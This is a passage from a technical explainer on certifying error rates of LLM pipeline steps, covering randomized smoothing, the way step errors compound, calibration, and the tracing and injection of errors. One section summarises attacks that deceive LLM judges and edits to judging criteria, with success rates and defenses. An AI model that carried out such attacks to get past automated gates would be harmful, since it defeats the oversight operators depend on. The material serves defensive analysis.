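| Olmo 3 7B, format | 8.9% | 36.4% | −3.7% |
| Qwen 3 8B, format | 9.4% | 55.7% | −2.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, text | 20.7% | 29.5% | −16.4% |
| Olmo 3 7B, text | 8.8% | 13.5% | −12.8% |
| Qwen 3 8B, text | 32.4% | 63.8% | −1.1% |

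In the tests, answers to altered versions of the certified cases were almost always correct, so the certificates were conservative. But Llama's improvement on altered text came with a loss of about a sixth of its accuracy on unaltered inputs. The tests included only tasks on which alterations had reduced accuracy by more than one percentage point, so the low starting figures come from tasks already known to be fragile.

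The method needs access to the model's weights, which rules out most commercial models. The certificates apply to classification where the first token gives the answer, and they cover random changes but not hostile ones. They also provide only weak guarantees for cases nobody has checked. For Qwen under format changes, the corrected guarantee was, on average, that at least 37.9% of altered new cases would be classified correctly. Sampling altered claims and counting the errors would usually give the retailer a much stronger overall guarantee.

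### Voting over many altered versions

Under a margin certificate, some altered versions of an input can still fail, and an attacker needs only one of them. Randomized smoothing aims to protect against every change within a limit. It replaces the single model call with a vote over many random versions of the input, so that no small change can affect enough votes to reverse the result.

*CluCERT*, which Wang, Jin and colleagues (2026) present in *CluCERT*, applies the method to text as follows.

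1. A language model ranks the words by importance, and the program keeps the n most important ones.
2. The program randomly chooses s of these words to leave alone and replaces the others with words of similar meaning. It does this 1,000 times.
3. It groups the resulting versions by meaning and discards those outside the largest group.
4. The model classifies each remaining version, and the most common answer becomes the verdict.
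5. A Clopper–Pearson interval gives a lower limit, p, on the true vote share of that answer.
6. The program finds the largest number of changed words, d, that could not overturn the majority.

The last step works because an opponent's change should affect only those versions that leave at least one changed word in place. If the opponent changes d of the n words, the share of such versions is

Δ = 1 − C(n − d, s) / C(n, s)

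With two possible verdicts, the majority verdict holds if p − γΔ > 1/2, where γ is the highest probability that the answer changes when a version contains a changed word. Setting γ to 1 is always valid.

Suppose n = 20, s = 4, and 860 of 1,000 versions come out as "covered", so p is about 84%. Changing one word affects 20% of the versions, so "covered" keeps at least 64% of the vote. Changing two words affects 37% and could reduce its share to 47%, which is below half, so the certified range is one word.

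Wang and colleagues approximate γ by the vote share instead of setting it to 1. They assume that the model's answer is roughly independent of whether a version contains a changed word. With γ = 0.86, the guaranteed share after two changed words rises to 52%, and the certified range doubles. Nobody has proved that the approximation is safe for a particular input.

The proof also assumes that when the program replaces a word, the resulting version is the same whether or not the opponent had changed that word. This is true if the program leaves a blank, but a synonym for the opponent's word may differ from a synonym for the original. The published ranges are therefore better read as estimates than as strict guarantees. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (Kumarappan and Mehrotra, 2025) shows a similar weakness in an earlier smoothing method, which assumed that attacks always fail once enough characters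 change. In tests, the attacks' success declined only gradually.

With ChatGPT-3.5, the average range was 1.58 words for judging sentiment, 3.51 for sorting news by topic and 1.16 for math problems. Wang and colleagues also ran two standard automated attacks against Vicuna, a small open model. With *CluCERT*, the attacks still succeeded 27% to 30% of the time on news and 31% to 41% on sentiment, compared with 43% to 52% across the two tasks with an older smoothing method.

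As with Mouzouni's reliability level, the retailer would have to run the vote on every claim, not only during certification. With 1,000 versions per claim, that would take up to two million model calls a day instead of 2,000. *CluCERT* is about 6.8 times faster than an earlier method, mainly because it finds synonyms without using a language model, but the retailer's model still has to classify the versions.

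### Changed words and changed meaning

The number of changed words is a poor measure of whether two texts mean the same thing. Suppose a step judges customers' messages directly, the policy allows returns within 30 days of delivery, and a customer writes on 5 June. The step should refuse a refund if the message says "The kettle arrived on 3 May" but grant one if it says "The kettle arrived on 13 May". If the step's verdict on the first message is certified to hold under any one-word change, it must give both messages the same verdict, which will be wrong for one of them. Math problems have the same difficulty, since changing one number usually changes the answer.

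Many harmless rewordings are also far outside the range. For example, "My parcel never came" and "I'm still waiting for the delivery" share no words. The limit counts replacements in a text of fixed length, so it doesn't cover an added sentence either. *CluCERT* certifies the shortened text, so a change to the customer's full message can fall outside the guarantee if it leads the program to keep different words.

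Smoothing suits tasks where the answer depends on the overall meaning of a text, such as sorting news by topic. It works poorly for the refund policy step, where a single date or amount can decide the case.

### When the opponent chooses the case

A sampling certificate assumes that future cases come from the same population as the test cases. Someone who controls part of the text can break that assumption by choosing the case. Suppose the step wrongly approves one unusual kind of message, which ordinary customers send once in 10,000 claims. A random test of 1,000 claims has a 90% chance of containing no such message, and the step can still meet its error budget. Anyone who discovers the weakness can use it in every claim they submit.

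If a share h of claims is hostile and the step gets a share a of them wrong, its overall error rate is

(1 − h) × e + h × a

where e is the error rate on ordinary claims. The certificate limits only e. The opponents determine h and can raise a by repeating whatever works.

*Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Al Masoud, Anju and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 45 studies on the security of models that judge text, a role close to that of a gate. In one study, attacks deceived open models 50–68% of the time on average, and GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus 27–44% of the time. Another found that changing the prompt template alone could shift a judge's resistance by up to 40 percentage points. The models are now old, so these rates may not apply to current ones.

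Defenses helped, but attackers still got past single defenses 32–67% of the time. Committees of seven models with different architectures did best, reducing the attack success rate to as low as 10–19%. Suppose the retailer's step errs on 1.2% of ordinary claims and has a 2% error budget. If half of hostile claims succeed, the step exceeds its budget once hostile claims make up more than 1.6% of all claims. If a committee cuts their success rate to 15%, that threshold rises to 5.8%, but each claim then needs seven model calls. The retailer can't know in advance what share of claims will be hostile.

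Resistance to known attacks doesn't show that a step will resist new ones. Al Masoud and colleagues describe a commercial judging platform that withstood conventional attacks until researchers combined two techniques and raised its average scores from about 1.5 to more than 6. A security test can find weaknesses and measure how often particular attacks work, but it can't set an upper limit on how often new attacks will succeed.

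An opponent may also change the judge's instructions instead of the text it reads. In another study in the review, small edits to the written judging criteria cut accuracy by up to 27.9% on the targeted tasks, while the judge still did well on its validation benchmark. Independent evaluators rated the edited criteria more highly than the originals. This is another reason to control who can edit the prompt and to void the certificate after any edit.

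When the step reads text from outsiders, the retailer can certify its error rate on ordinary claims and separately report how it performed against specified attacks. Code can limit the loss from a successful attack, for example by enforcing a maximum refund.

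## How do the error rates of single steps combine into a pipeline's error rate?

A certificate for the policy step limits how often that step errs, but a customer gets the combined result of all four steps. People usually estimate a pipeline's success rate by multiplying the success rates of its steps. If each step of the refund pipeline is right on 98% of claims, the estimate is

0.98^4 = 92.2%

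At 2,000 claims a day, each step makes 40 errors and the pipeline gets about 155 claims wrong. The estimated share of fully correct runs falls quickly as pipelines get longer. If each step is right 99% of the time, only 36.6% of 100-step runs would be fully correct, and *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) notes that the share is already below one half at 69 steps. *Less Is More* (Narasimhan, 2026) uses the same calculation to argue for limiting how much a model decides. In its example, four tool calls at 90% accuracy would succeed about 66% of the time.

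The product rests on three assumptions.

- Independence: an error at one step makes an error at another step neither more nor less likely.
- No recovery: no later step corrects an earlier error.
- Every error is fatal: one wrong step makes the final result wrong.

All three assumptions can fail in the refund pipeline. A rambling message is hard for both the extraction step and the classification step, so their errors tend to fall on the same claims. A later check may catch a delivery date in the future. And if the classification step labels a broken kettle "change of mind" but the policy covers both cases, the customer still gets the refund.

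### Multiplying the right numbers

An exact version of the rule needs no independence. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, write the probability R that all N steps are right as

R = q_1 × q_2 × ... × q_N

where q_t is the probability that step t is right given that all earlier steps were right. Suppose each step is right on 98% of all claims, but steps 2 to 4 are each right on 99% of the claims that have had no error so far. Then R is 0.98 × 0.99^3, or 95.1%, and 98 claims a day contain an error instead of 155. The simple product is too low because it also counts errors on claims that had already gone wrong.

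If the retailer knows only each step's error rate, it can still find upper and lower bounds for R. At best, all four steps make their errors on the same 2% of claims, and the pipeline is right on 98%. At worst, no claim has more than one error, so the error rates add up to 8% and the pipeline is right on 92%.

| Steps | Each step right | Lowest possible R | Product | Highest possible R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
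| 4 | 98% | 92% | 92.2% | 98% |
| 10 | 99.9% | 99% | 99.0% | 99.9% |
| 10 | 90% | 0% | 34.9% | 90% |
| 100 | 99% | 0% | 36.6% | 99% |

In the first two rows, multiplying gives an error rate close to the worst case. A retailer with a few accurate steps can therefore add up their error rates instead. The sum never understates the pipeline's error rate, whatever the dependence between steps, and is only slightly higher than the result of multiplying. In the last two rows, the separate rates leave a very wide range of possible pipeline error rates, which only data on whole runs can narrow.

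### Errors that later steps correct

To allow for recovery, we can treat the case as either correct or wrong after each step. Let a be the probability that a step turns a correct case into a wrong one, and r the probability that it corrects a wrong one. Then

next error rate = old rate × (1 − r) + (1 − old rate) × a

If each step gets 2% of correct inputs wrong (a = 2%) and never corrects an earlier error, the pipeline's error rate after four steps is 7.8%. If each step also corrects half of the errors it receives (r = 50%), the rate rises from 2.0% after the first step to 3.0%, 3.4% and 3.6% after the next three. After 100 steps, the error rate is 87% without correction, but with r = 50% it levels off at a/(a + r), or 3.8%.

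A step can correct an error only if it has the information needed to detect it. The policy step doesn't receive the customer's message, so it can't detect when the extraction step has misread a date as another plausible one. For that error, r is zero unless the retailer adds a check of the date against the message. No step can undo a payment that has already gone out.

Wang and colleagues add a third state for such irreversible failures. In their example, which uses invented numbers, each step has a 3% chance of introducing an error, and an uncorrected error has a 5% chance per step of becoming irreversible. If steps never correct errors, about 10% of runs avoid irreversible failure for 100 steps. If steps correct a quarter of the errors they receive, about 60% of runs do. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) fits models of this kind to recorded agent runs. It also checks the fit, which matters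 because the models assume that the next state depends only on the current one.

Lin and colleagues measured recovery in ALFWorld, a simulated household where an agent carries out tasks. A planning program calculates the agent's distance from its goal after every step, and a step counts as wrong if it increases that distance. Two small open models, Qwen3.5-9B and Llama 3.1 8B, had up to 50 steps per task. After their first error, they got back to the earlier distance in about 60% of runs, but completed the task in only 10% and 8%, respectively. Lin and colleagues attribute this to the steps the agents used to undo the damage. Harder tasks may also have caused both the errors and the failures. Either way, a high r doesn't ensure a good outcome if the pipeline limits steps or time.

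An estimate of r must include runs that succeeded. Wang and colleagues examined 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems and found no case in which a response to an error corrected it. This doesn't mean that r was zero, because the sample excluded runs that recovered and succeeded. In 72% of the failed runs, the record contained evidence of the error before the failure, and usually no agent acted on it, which suggests where a check could help.

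### Do correlated errors make long tasks fail more often?

Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026) argue in *Beyond pass@1* that an agent that makes one mistake tends to persist in it, so errors are positively correlated and long tasks fail far more often than the product of the steps' success rates predicts. By contrast, Lin and colleagues prove that a pipeline succeeds at least as often as that product predicts if each step's overall success rate stays fixed and success at each step has a non-negative correlation with all earlier steps having been right.

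Two steps are enough to test the claims. Suppose each step errs on 10% of cases. If the errors are independent, both steps are right on 81%. If they always fall on the same cases, the correlation is perfect and both steps are right on 90%. For correlations in between, Lin and colleagues give the formula

Pr(both right) = p_1 p_2 + ρ √(p_1(1 − p_1)) √(p_2(1 − p_2))

where p_1 and p_2 are the success rates and ρ is the correlation. A correlation of 0.5 gives 85.5%.

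Khanal and colleagues derive an upper limit on the probability that all T steps are right:

exp(−εT − ρ′ε²T(T − 1)/2)

Here ε is a step's error rate, and ρ′ε² is the covariance between errors at two steps. When the two steps always err together, the covariance is 0.09 and the formula gives a limit of 75%. The true figure is 90%, so the limit is wrong. They also write that the probability of failure grows at least in proportion to e^(ρT), which can't be true for long tasks because a probability can't exceed 1.

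The derivation starts from the correct observation that correlation makes the number of errors per run more variable. But if the average number of errors stays the same, more runs with many errors mean more runs with none. *Toward Epistemic Stability* (2026), which doesn't measure the correlation, makes a similar mistake when it says that clustered errors can push the chance of a fully correct output below the product of the steps' success rates.

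The argument about persistent mistakes rests on a confusion between correlation and an error rate that rises during the run. In the table, the first step always errs on 10% of cases.

| Second step | Error rate after a right first step | Error rate after a wrong first step | Overall error rate | Product of overall success rates | Both right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 10% | 10% | 10% | 81% | 81% |
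| Errs on the same cases | 0% | 100% | 10% | 81% | 90% |
| Gets worse after an error | 10% | 50% | 14% | 77.4% | 81% |
| Harder in every case | 20% | 20% | 20% | 72% | 72% |

In the third row, an error in the first step makes an error in the second more likely, but both steps are still right on 81% of cases because the extra errors occur only in cases that had already gone wrong. In the last row, the errors are uncorrelated, but success falls to 72% because later steps are harder. A prediction based on the first step's error rate would be 81%, which is too high.

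Errors tend to follow errors. Wang and colleagues cite a coding agent whose edits eventually succeeded 90.5% of the time, but only 57.2% after a failed edit. An agent that gets worse after an error is less likely to correct it, but this doesn't reduce the share of runs without any error.

### What the two papers measured

Khanal and colleagues ran ten open models on 396 tasks, for a total of 23,392 runs, and grouped the tasks by how long they would take a person. Average success fell from 76.3% on tasks of up to five minutes to 52.1% on tasks of two hours or more. They predicted each model's success on longer tasks by raising its success rate on short tasks to a power. Qwen3 30B solved 75.8% of short tasks, so if long tasks took four times as many steps, it should have solved 0.758^4, or 33.0%, of them, but it solved 22.2%. Mistral Nemo solved 12.1% of medium tasks, compared with a predicted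 28.6%.

These two examples aren't typical. By the same calculation, six of the ten models did worse than predicted on medium tasks, but only two did on long ones. Mistral Small solved 62.6% of the long tasks, more than twice the predicted 29.5%. Some of the differences are within sampling error. The multiples of two and four are also rough guesses, because tasks that take people longer don't always take an agent more steps.

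Khanal and colleagues see early failures as another sign of correlation between step errors. For GLM-4.5 Air, the share of runs that ended before the agent completed even the first subtask rose from 1% on short tasks to 25% on the longest. But errors in earlier subtasks can't explain these failures, and longer tasks may simply be harder from the start. As tasks got longer, the average score for partial completion fell from 0.90 to 0.44 in software engineering, but only from 0.74 to 0.71 in document processing. Success fell on longer tasks, but the study didn't measure success rates for single steps, so it can't show that correlation is the cause.

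Lin and colleagues measured single steps in 512 ALFWorld runs with Qwen3.5-9B. Multiplying the step success rates gave a 49.0% chance of no error through step 20, but the actual rate was 62.2%. Through step 50, the product was 13.9% and the actual rate 27.4%. Under a lenient definition of a correct step, the correlation between a step's success and an error-free run up to that point was small (0.04 within the same game), but it rose to 0.18 and 0.40 under stricter definitions. With Llama, the correlation was indistinguishable from zero under the lenient definition and clearly positive under the stricter ones. These results come from small models in one simulated environment, but the product underestimated the chance of an error-free run, as the algebra predicts.

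The error rate per step can also stay level over a long task. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) found that it barely changed in larger versions of the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks between pegs. A separate model call handled each step, with the same strategy in every prompt. Each step in the refund pipeline also gets a fresh prompt, so the error rate is less likely to rise with length than that of an agent whose prompt keeps growing.

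### Calibrated steps and calibrated runs

Many steps report a confidence with their answer. Lin and colleagues use a coin toss to show that multiplying these confidences can give the wrong probability that the whole run is right, even if each step is perfectly calibrated. Suppose two steps are both right when a hidden coin lands heads and both wrong when it lands tails. Each reports 50% confidence and is right half the time. The product is 25%, but the run is right 50% of the time. If the first step is instead right only on heads and the second only on tails, the confidences and their product stay the same, but the run is never right.

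Poor calibration of single steps can distort an estimate of a pipeline's success rate more than dependence between the steps does. Lin and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-32B sets of four unrelated math problems in one conversation. The product of the model's stated confidences averaged 84.0%, but it solved all four problems in only 42.0% of sets. The product of its actual success rates on the single problems was 37.2%. Overconfidence therefore raised the estimate by 46.8 percentage points, while treating the problems as independent lowered it by 4.8. When the model answered the problems in separate conversations, the product of its success rates was 39.2%, close to the 38.0% of sets in which it solved all four.

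A pipeline could instead ask the model during the run how likely the final result is to be right. In ALFWorld, Qwen3.5-9B's forecasts were on average 12 percentage points too low over the first ten steps and 42 points too high over the last ten. These errors partly cancel in an average over all steps. Lin and colleagues tested Gemini 3.1 Pro on shorter question-answering tasks, where its forecasts were too high from the start and more so later on. In ALFWorld, a forecast based only on the number of steps taken beat both Qwen's and Llama's own forecasts, and Llama's were on average higher for runs that failed than for runs that succeeded. An operator who wants to defer doubtful runs needs to test the forecasts against final outcomes, separately for early and late steps.

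### Certifying each step or the whole run

Suppose a pipeline has ten steps, and its operator wants to certify that at most 1% of runs end in a wrong result. The direct way is to sample whole runs and check only the final results. By the zero-error formula, 299 sampled runs with no wrong final results are enough to certify the 1% limit at 95% confidence, regardless of the number of steps or how their errors depend on each other.

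The alternative is to certify each step and add up the limits. Ten limits of 0.1% add up to 1%. For 95% confidence that all ten hold, the Bonferroni correction allows each limit only a 0.5% risk of being false, which requires 5,296 error-free cases per step. If the operator certified each step at the usual 95%, the confidence that all ten limits hold could be as low as 50%. Similarly, four certificates like the one for the policy step, each with a 2% limit at 95% confidence, guarantee only 80% confidence that the refund pipeline errs on at most 8% of claims.

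Ten separate step tests are also much less likely to all finish without an error than one test of the whole pipeline. Suppose each step errs once in 20,000 cases, which is one-twentieth of its allowed rate, and every error makes the final result wrong. The test of 299 whole runs would find no errors 86% of the time, but all ten step tests would find none only 7% of the time.

| | Certifying ten steps | Certifying whole runs |
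|---|---|---|
| Clean cases needed | 5,296 per step | 299 runs |
| Answers to mark | 52,960 | 299 |
| Harmless or corrected errors | Count as errors | Don't count |
| If the test finds errors | Shows which step made them | Shows only that the result was wrong |
| If step 7 changes | Steps 1–6 keep their certificates | The certificate ends |

From the step certificates, an operator can see which steps to work on and which are still certified after a change. If step 7 changes, steps 8 to 10 also need new tests because their inputs may have changed. The certificate for whole runs covers what the customer cares about, but someone has to trace each failure to its cause. It also counts a right result as a success even if the run skipped a required check or made two errors that cancelled out.

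Guarantees that hold only on average need fewer test cases. *Compositional Conformal Risk Control for Multi-Stage LLM Cascades* (2026) gives each step a share of the total error budget, tests each step against its share and adds up the shares. A step with budget α_k and n_k test cases can't pass if α_k is below 1/(n_k + 1), even if it makes no errors. A step with a 0.1% share therefore needs at least 999 test cases, compared with 99 for an average guarantee of 1% on whole runs.

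*PASC* (2026) sets one threshold for the whole pipeline instead of dividing the error budget among the steps. Each step returns a set of possible answers, and a run counts as covered if every set contains the right one. The method finds the worst step score in each test case and sets the threshold from these scores. On a three-step pipeline that identifies names in text, it covered 96.4% of cases, compared with 86.5% when the steps were calibrated separately and 93.4% with a Bonferroni correction. With six steps, separate calibration covered only 53%, which is what six independent steps with 90% coverage each would give. The method still needs the right answer for every step of each test case, so it does not reduce the amount of marking.

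If a pipeline checks each result and tries again after a rejection, the rate that matters is the share of accepted results that are wrong. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?*, prove that the whole run is right with a probability of at least

[(1 − ρ^R)(1 − α)]^N

In this formula, ρ is the highest probability that the check rejects an attempt, R is now the number of attempts allowed per step, and α is the highest error rate among accepted results. Repeated attempts at one step must be independent of each other, given what came before, but different steps don't have to be.

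If ten steps each have ρ = 50% and α = 1%, ten attempts per step give a guarantee of 89.6%, and more attempts can't raise it above 90.4%. Retries reduce the number of runs that stop without an acceptable result, but they don't make accepted results more accurate. To guarantee 99% over ten steps, α must be below about 0.1%. The limits ρ and α must also hold after every possible correct history, and an average over a sample can't show this.

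### Testing a step on the inputs it really gets

Error limits for single steps add up to a limit for the pipeline only if the tests use the inputs that upstream steps produce. Suppose the extraction step writes 3 May as "03/05" and the policy step reads this as 5 March. If the retailer tests the policy step on records in which staff wrote out the month, the test won't reveal this error. A test of the extraction step may also miss it, because the reviewers read "03/05" as 3 May. Both steps can then pass their tests even though the pipeline wrongly refuses refunds.

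The tester can draw real claims, run the pipeline and mark each step's answer against the input it received. The sum of the steps' error rates is then an upper bound on the share of runs in which any step goes wrong. Alternatively, the tester can keep only the claims on which all earlier steps were right, which gives the conditional rates q_t in the exact rule. The Towers of Hanoi study estimated its step success rate this way, by running random steps and assuming that every earlier step was correct. This was easy because the disks have only one correct position before each move, and it is known. A correct refund record can take many forms, so the tester has to collect the correct records that the extraction step actually writes.

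In experiments by Liu and colleagues, four DeepSeek models solved the second of two unrelated math problems 36.2% of the time when the prompt contained nothing from the first, and 57.2% of the time when it included an answer to the first. The instructions also differed between the two prompts, so the added answer may not have caused the difference. Either way, a success rate measured with one prompt would have been badly wrong for the other, even though the problem was the same.

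Even if every step is correct on real inputs, the result can be wrong if the definition of "correct" leaves out something the result depends on. In ALFWorld, Lin and colleagues' counts imply that about a fifth of Qwen3.5-9B's runs without a wrong step still failed, probably because a step that made no progress counted as right. In the refund pipeline, every step can handle its input correctly and the customer can still get the wrong decision if the record has no field for something the policy depends on, such as whether the customer has already sent the item back. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026), a review of 27 papers on agents, concludes that competence at sub-skills doesn't reliably add up to success on the whole task. A retailer that certifies its steps should therefore also check the final results of a few hundred whole runs against the customers' original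 messages.

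## How is the spread of an error from step to step measured?

A test of whole runs doesn't show where an error began or why no later step stopped it. The recovery model in the previous section also requires knowing how often each step spoils a correct case and how often it repairs a wrong one. Researchers study the spread of errors in three ways.

- Tracing: they collect runs that failed on their own and look for the step where each one first went wrong.
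- Injection: they put a known error into a run, such as a delivery date of 3 May instead of 13 May, and follow what later steps do with it.
- Matched runs: they run the same case with and without the error, keep everything else the same, and compare the results.

Tracing covers errors that really occur, but it can't prove that a suspicious step caused the failure. Injection shows what follows from a particular error, but not how often that error occurs. Matched runs can show how much of the difference in results the error caused, but they at least double the number of runs needed, and the tester has to control everything else that could change the result.

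### Tracing failures to their origin

Barrak (2025), in *Traceability and Accountability in Role-Specialized Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines*, traced errors through a pipeline of three agents. A planner proposes an answer to a multiple-choice question, an executor solves the question after seeing the planner's answer, and a critic reviews the result and gives the final answer. Barrak ran GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro in eight arrangements on 673 questions about code, logic and standard exam subjects. Every agent answers with a letter, so Barrak could check each agent's answer against the answer key.

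Barrak concludes that the vast majority of unrepaired failures began with the planner. We can check this for the exam questions by converting the published percentages back into counts.

| Agent | Wrong answers repaired | Right answers spoiled | Wrong answers afterwards, in 2,104 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planner | – | – | 377 |
| Executor | 101 | 11 | 287 |
| Critic | 78 | 19 | 228 |

The critic spoiled 19 answers and the executor 11, so at least 198 of the 228 final failures (87%) began with the planner. Barrak labels the repair rates as results for all three sets of questions, but they exactly reproduce the failures on the exam questions. The counts also give the recovery model's two rates. The executor and the critic each repaired about 27% of the wrong answers they received and spoiled 1% or less of the right ones.

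The planner's own error rate varied with the model and the questions, from 0.8% to 15.2% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, from 3.9% to 22.0% for Claude Sonnet 4, and from 11.0% to 40.5% for GPT-4o. These results are for the models of 2025, and current models would make fewer errors on such questions.

Part of the planner's share comes from Barrak's rule for assigning blame. If the planner, the executor and the critic are all wrong, the failure counts as the planner's. A question too hard for all three agents therefore counts against the planner, even if a better plan wouldn't have helped. The rule also requires a correct answer to check each agent's output against. In the refund pipeline, someone would have to write the correct record, label and verdict for each failed claim.

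A model can try to find the faulty step from a run's log without such labels. Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, gave twelve models the logs of failed runs and asked them to name the earliest step that caused the failure. On short logs, which averaged nine steps, the best model was GPT-5.6 Terra, which named the right step in 52% of cases. On long logs, which averaged 29 steps, the best was Claude Opus 4.8, at 39%. Naming the right agent was easier, and Claude Opus 5 did so on 67% of the short logs and 82% of the long ones. There were only 63 short and 28 long logs, so the ranking of the models is uncertain.

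The internal activations of small models contain more information about the faulty step than their answers do. Zheng and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the activations of Qwen 7B, and these identified the faulty step in 48% of the short logs, compared with at most 14% for the model's own answers. This approach needs access to the model's weights and a set of labeled logs for training.

High scores on such tests can also be misleading. *ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) cites a finding that always naming the last step as the decisive one is right 67% to 96% of the time on existing test sets. This strategy does little better than chance when the test includes only failures whose decisive step a rerun can confirm.

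Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) argue in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* that even a careful reader of logs can't always tell a cause from something that merely occurs alongside it. They cite a study of failed multi-agent runs in which poor verification, one of the failure types, was also common in successful runs. A retailer might notice an odd date format in every wrongly refused claim and blame the extraction step, even though the same format appears in hundreds of claims that the pipeline decided correctly. To find out whether the format matters, the retailer has to change it and run the claims again.

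### Following an inserted error

*When Messages Go Wrong* (2026), a study of faults in the messages between agents, explains that many errors are too rare, too dependent on timing or too dangerous to study in a live system, so testers don't simply wait for them to occur.

Suppose the retailer puts a wrong delivery date into 500 correct records, and the policy step then reaches the wrong verdict on 300 of them. If the extraction step misreads 1% of dates, the share of claims that go wrong in this way is about

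1% × 300/500 = 0.6%

or 12 claims a day. This estimate is only as good as the resemblance between the inserted errors and the natural ones. A date that is one day off rarely moves a claim across the 30-day limit, but one that is ten days off often does.

In *The Hallucination Snowball*, Singh and Pawar (2026) inserted errors into a pipeline that writes financial reports. A researcher agent extracts figures from company filings, an analyst calculates changes and ratios, a writer turns them into prose, and a reviewer checks whether the report is consistent. Each agent sees only the text from the one before. After the researcher had finished, Singh and Pawar changed two or three figures per question, 346 in total across 140 questions, shifting amounts by 15% to 40% and percentages by 3 to 12 percentage points.

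In one example, an error changes the cost of goods sold from $63.1 billion to $71.2 billion. The analyst calculates an 8.3% rise from the wrong figure, the writer attributes the rise to supply problems, and the reviewer approves the explanation because it fits the other numbers.

Singh and Pawar checked the text after every agent in two ways. They had GPT-4o look for suspicious claims without giving it any reference figures, and they used a program to compare the numbers with the correct ones.

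| Text checked | Detected by GPT-4o | Detected by number matching |
|---|---|---|
| Researcher's figures | 72.0% | 91.9% |
| Analyst's calculations | 60.4% | 73.1% |
| Writer's report | 53.2% | 65.0% |
| Reviewed report | 50.9% | 67.1% |

Both methods detected fewer errors as the text moved through the pipeline, and most of the drop came in the first two handoffs. However, the percentages are out of all 346 false figures, including any that a later agent had left out. In a second experiment with a different model, about 39% of the false figures were missing from the final report even though no check was applied, so some of the decline in the table may come from figures that were no longer in the text. The study also gives no false alarm rate for GPT-4o, so we can't tell how many correct figures it flagged.

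### Did the earlier checks work better?

The second experiment used Gemini 2.5 Flash for all four agents and compared three versions of the pipeline. The first had no checks, and the second had a check after the reviewer. In the third, a gate after each of the first three agents compared the figures with reference values and passed a correction to the next agent.

| | No check | Check at the end | Gates between agents |
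|---|---|---|---|
| False figures that survived | 60.7% | 58.4% | 16.2% |
| Reports without a false figure | 18.6% | 20.0% | 68.6% |
| Quality score (1–5) | 4.16 | 4.44 | 3.93 |

Singh and Pawar conclude that "when you verify matters more than whether you verify". The experiment doesn't establish this, because the gates differed from the check at the end both in timing and in their ability to correct errors. The check at the end could detect a false figure, but nothing in the pipeline could then correct it. The check therefore couldn't lower the survival rate, and the difference between 60.7% and 58.4% is probably just variation between runs.

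A fair comparison would let the final check replace false figures or send the report back to the writer. In the first experiment, number matching still detected 67.1% of the false figures in the reviewed report, so such a check might have removed many of them. It would also have had to redo every calculation based on those figures, which is a good reason to check early, but the study doesn't measure how much this matters.

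The gates also took their reference values from the benchmark's correct answers. A retailer that already had a verified delivery date for every claim wouldn't need a model to extract one. Gates like these suit facts that the retailer can look up elsewhere, such as a delivery date in the courier's records.

Singh and Pawar use the gates' detection rates to predict how many errors would survive in other pipelines. The three gates detected 75.4%, 51.7% and 10.7% of the false figures, so the escape rates are 24.6%, 48.3% and 89.3%. Multiplying them gives

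0.246 × 0.483 × 0.893 = 10.6%

The actual survival rate was 16.2%, and the paper attributes the difference to reformatted numbers that the gates couldn't match. But the product predicts the share of figures that escape all three gates, so it should be compared with the 23.1% that the gates missed. The first gate caught 261 of the 346 figures. By the formula, the other two should have caught 48 of the remaining 85, but they caught only 5. All three gates use the same matching method and reference values, so a number format that gets past one will usually get past the others. The survival rate was lower than 23.1% because some of the missed figures dropped out of the report anyway.

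Few false figures were left for the third gate to find after the writer finished, so its low rate is also less alarming than it looks.

| Gate after | False figures still in the text | Detected, as a share of all 346 | Detected, as a share of those still there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher | 96.8% | 75.4% | 78% |
| Analyst | 70.2% | 51.7% | 74% |
| Writer | 24.6% | 10.7% | 43% |

If the gates detected only figures that were still in the text, as the last column assumes, the second gate worked almost as well as the first. The third did worse, but the false figures were not nearly as well hidden as the 89.3% escape rate suggests.

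Of the 266 figures the gates caught, 87 disappeared from the report without the right figure taking their place. Singh and Pawar blame these gaps for the lower quality score, although the two versions without gates already differed by 0.28 points. In the refund pipeline, a gate that deleted a wrong date without supplying the right one would leave the policy step with an incomplete record, so the claim should then go to a clerk.

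### Could the agent have known?

An agent that repeats an inserted error may have ignored evidence against it, or it may never have seen any. *SSCBench* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026) separates these cases in 1,191 runs of customer service agents. In one type of test, a customer wants to change a flight reservation, and the tool reports success but leaves the reservation unchanged. The agent can discover this by opening the reservation again.

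In the main analysis of this test, agents relied on the false report in 101 of 141 runs (72%). In 57 of those runs, the agent never saw the unchanged reservation. In 27, it saw the reservation only after first relying on the report, for instance by telling the customer that the flight was changed. In the remaining 17, it relied on the report after seeing the contrary evidence. The failure rate therefore mostly measures whether agents look for evidence and is a poor measure of how well they weigh it.

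GPT-5.6 Luna saw the reservation before relying on the change in all 29 of its runs, while DeepSeek V4 Pro did so in none of its 30. When the researchers removed an interface cue to read the reservation again, reliance on the false report rose from 76 runs to all 115 in a matched comparison. The point at which the same model saw the evidence for the same fault also varied, and 11 of 89 repeated combinations changed category between runs.

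An agent's final position isn't a good measure of its first mistake either. In 26 of the 27 runs in which the evidence came late, the agent had abandoned the false claim by the end. In the refund pipeline, a correction that late wouldn't recover a payment already made.

The scoring can also make an error appear to spread. *A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations* (Rodrigues, 2026) reexamined experiments in which three agents planned a trip and one had the wrong destination. A model judge had flagged every statement that conflicted with the facts. When the agents could read all of each other's messages, the share of statements flagged rose from 28.9% to 55.4%, and Rodrigues took this as evidence that the error was spreading.

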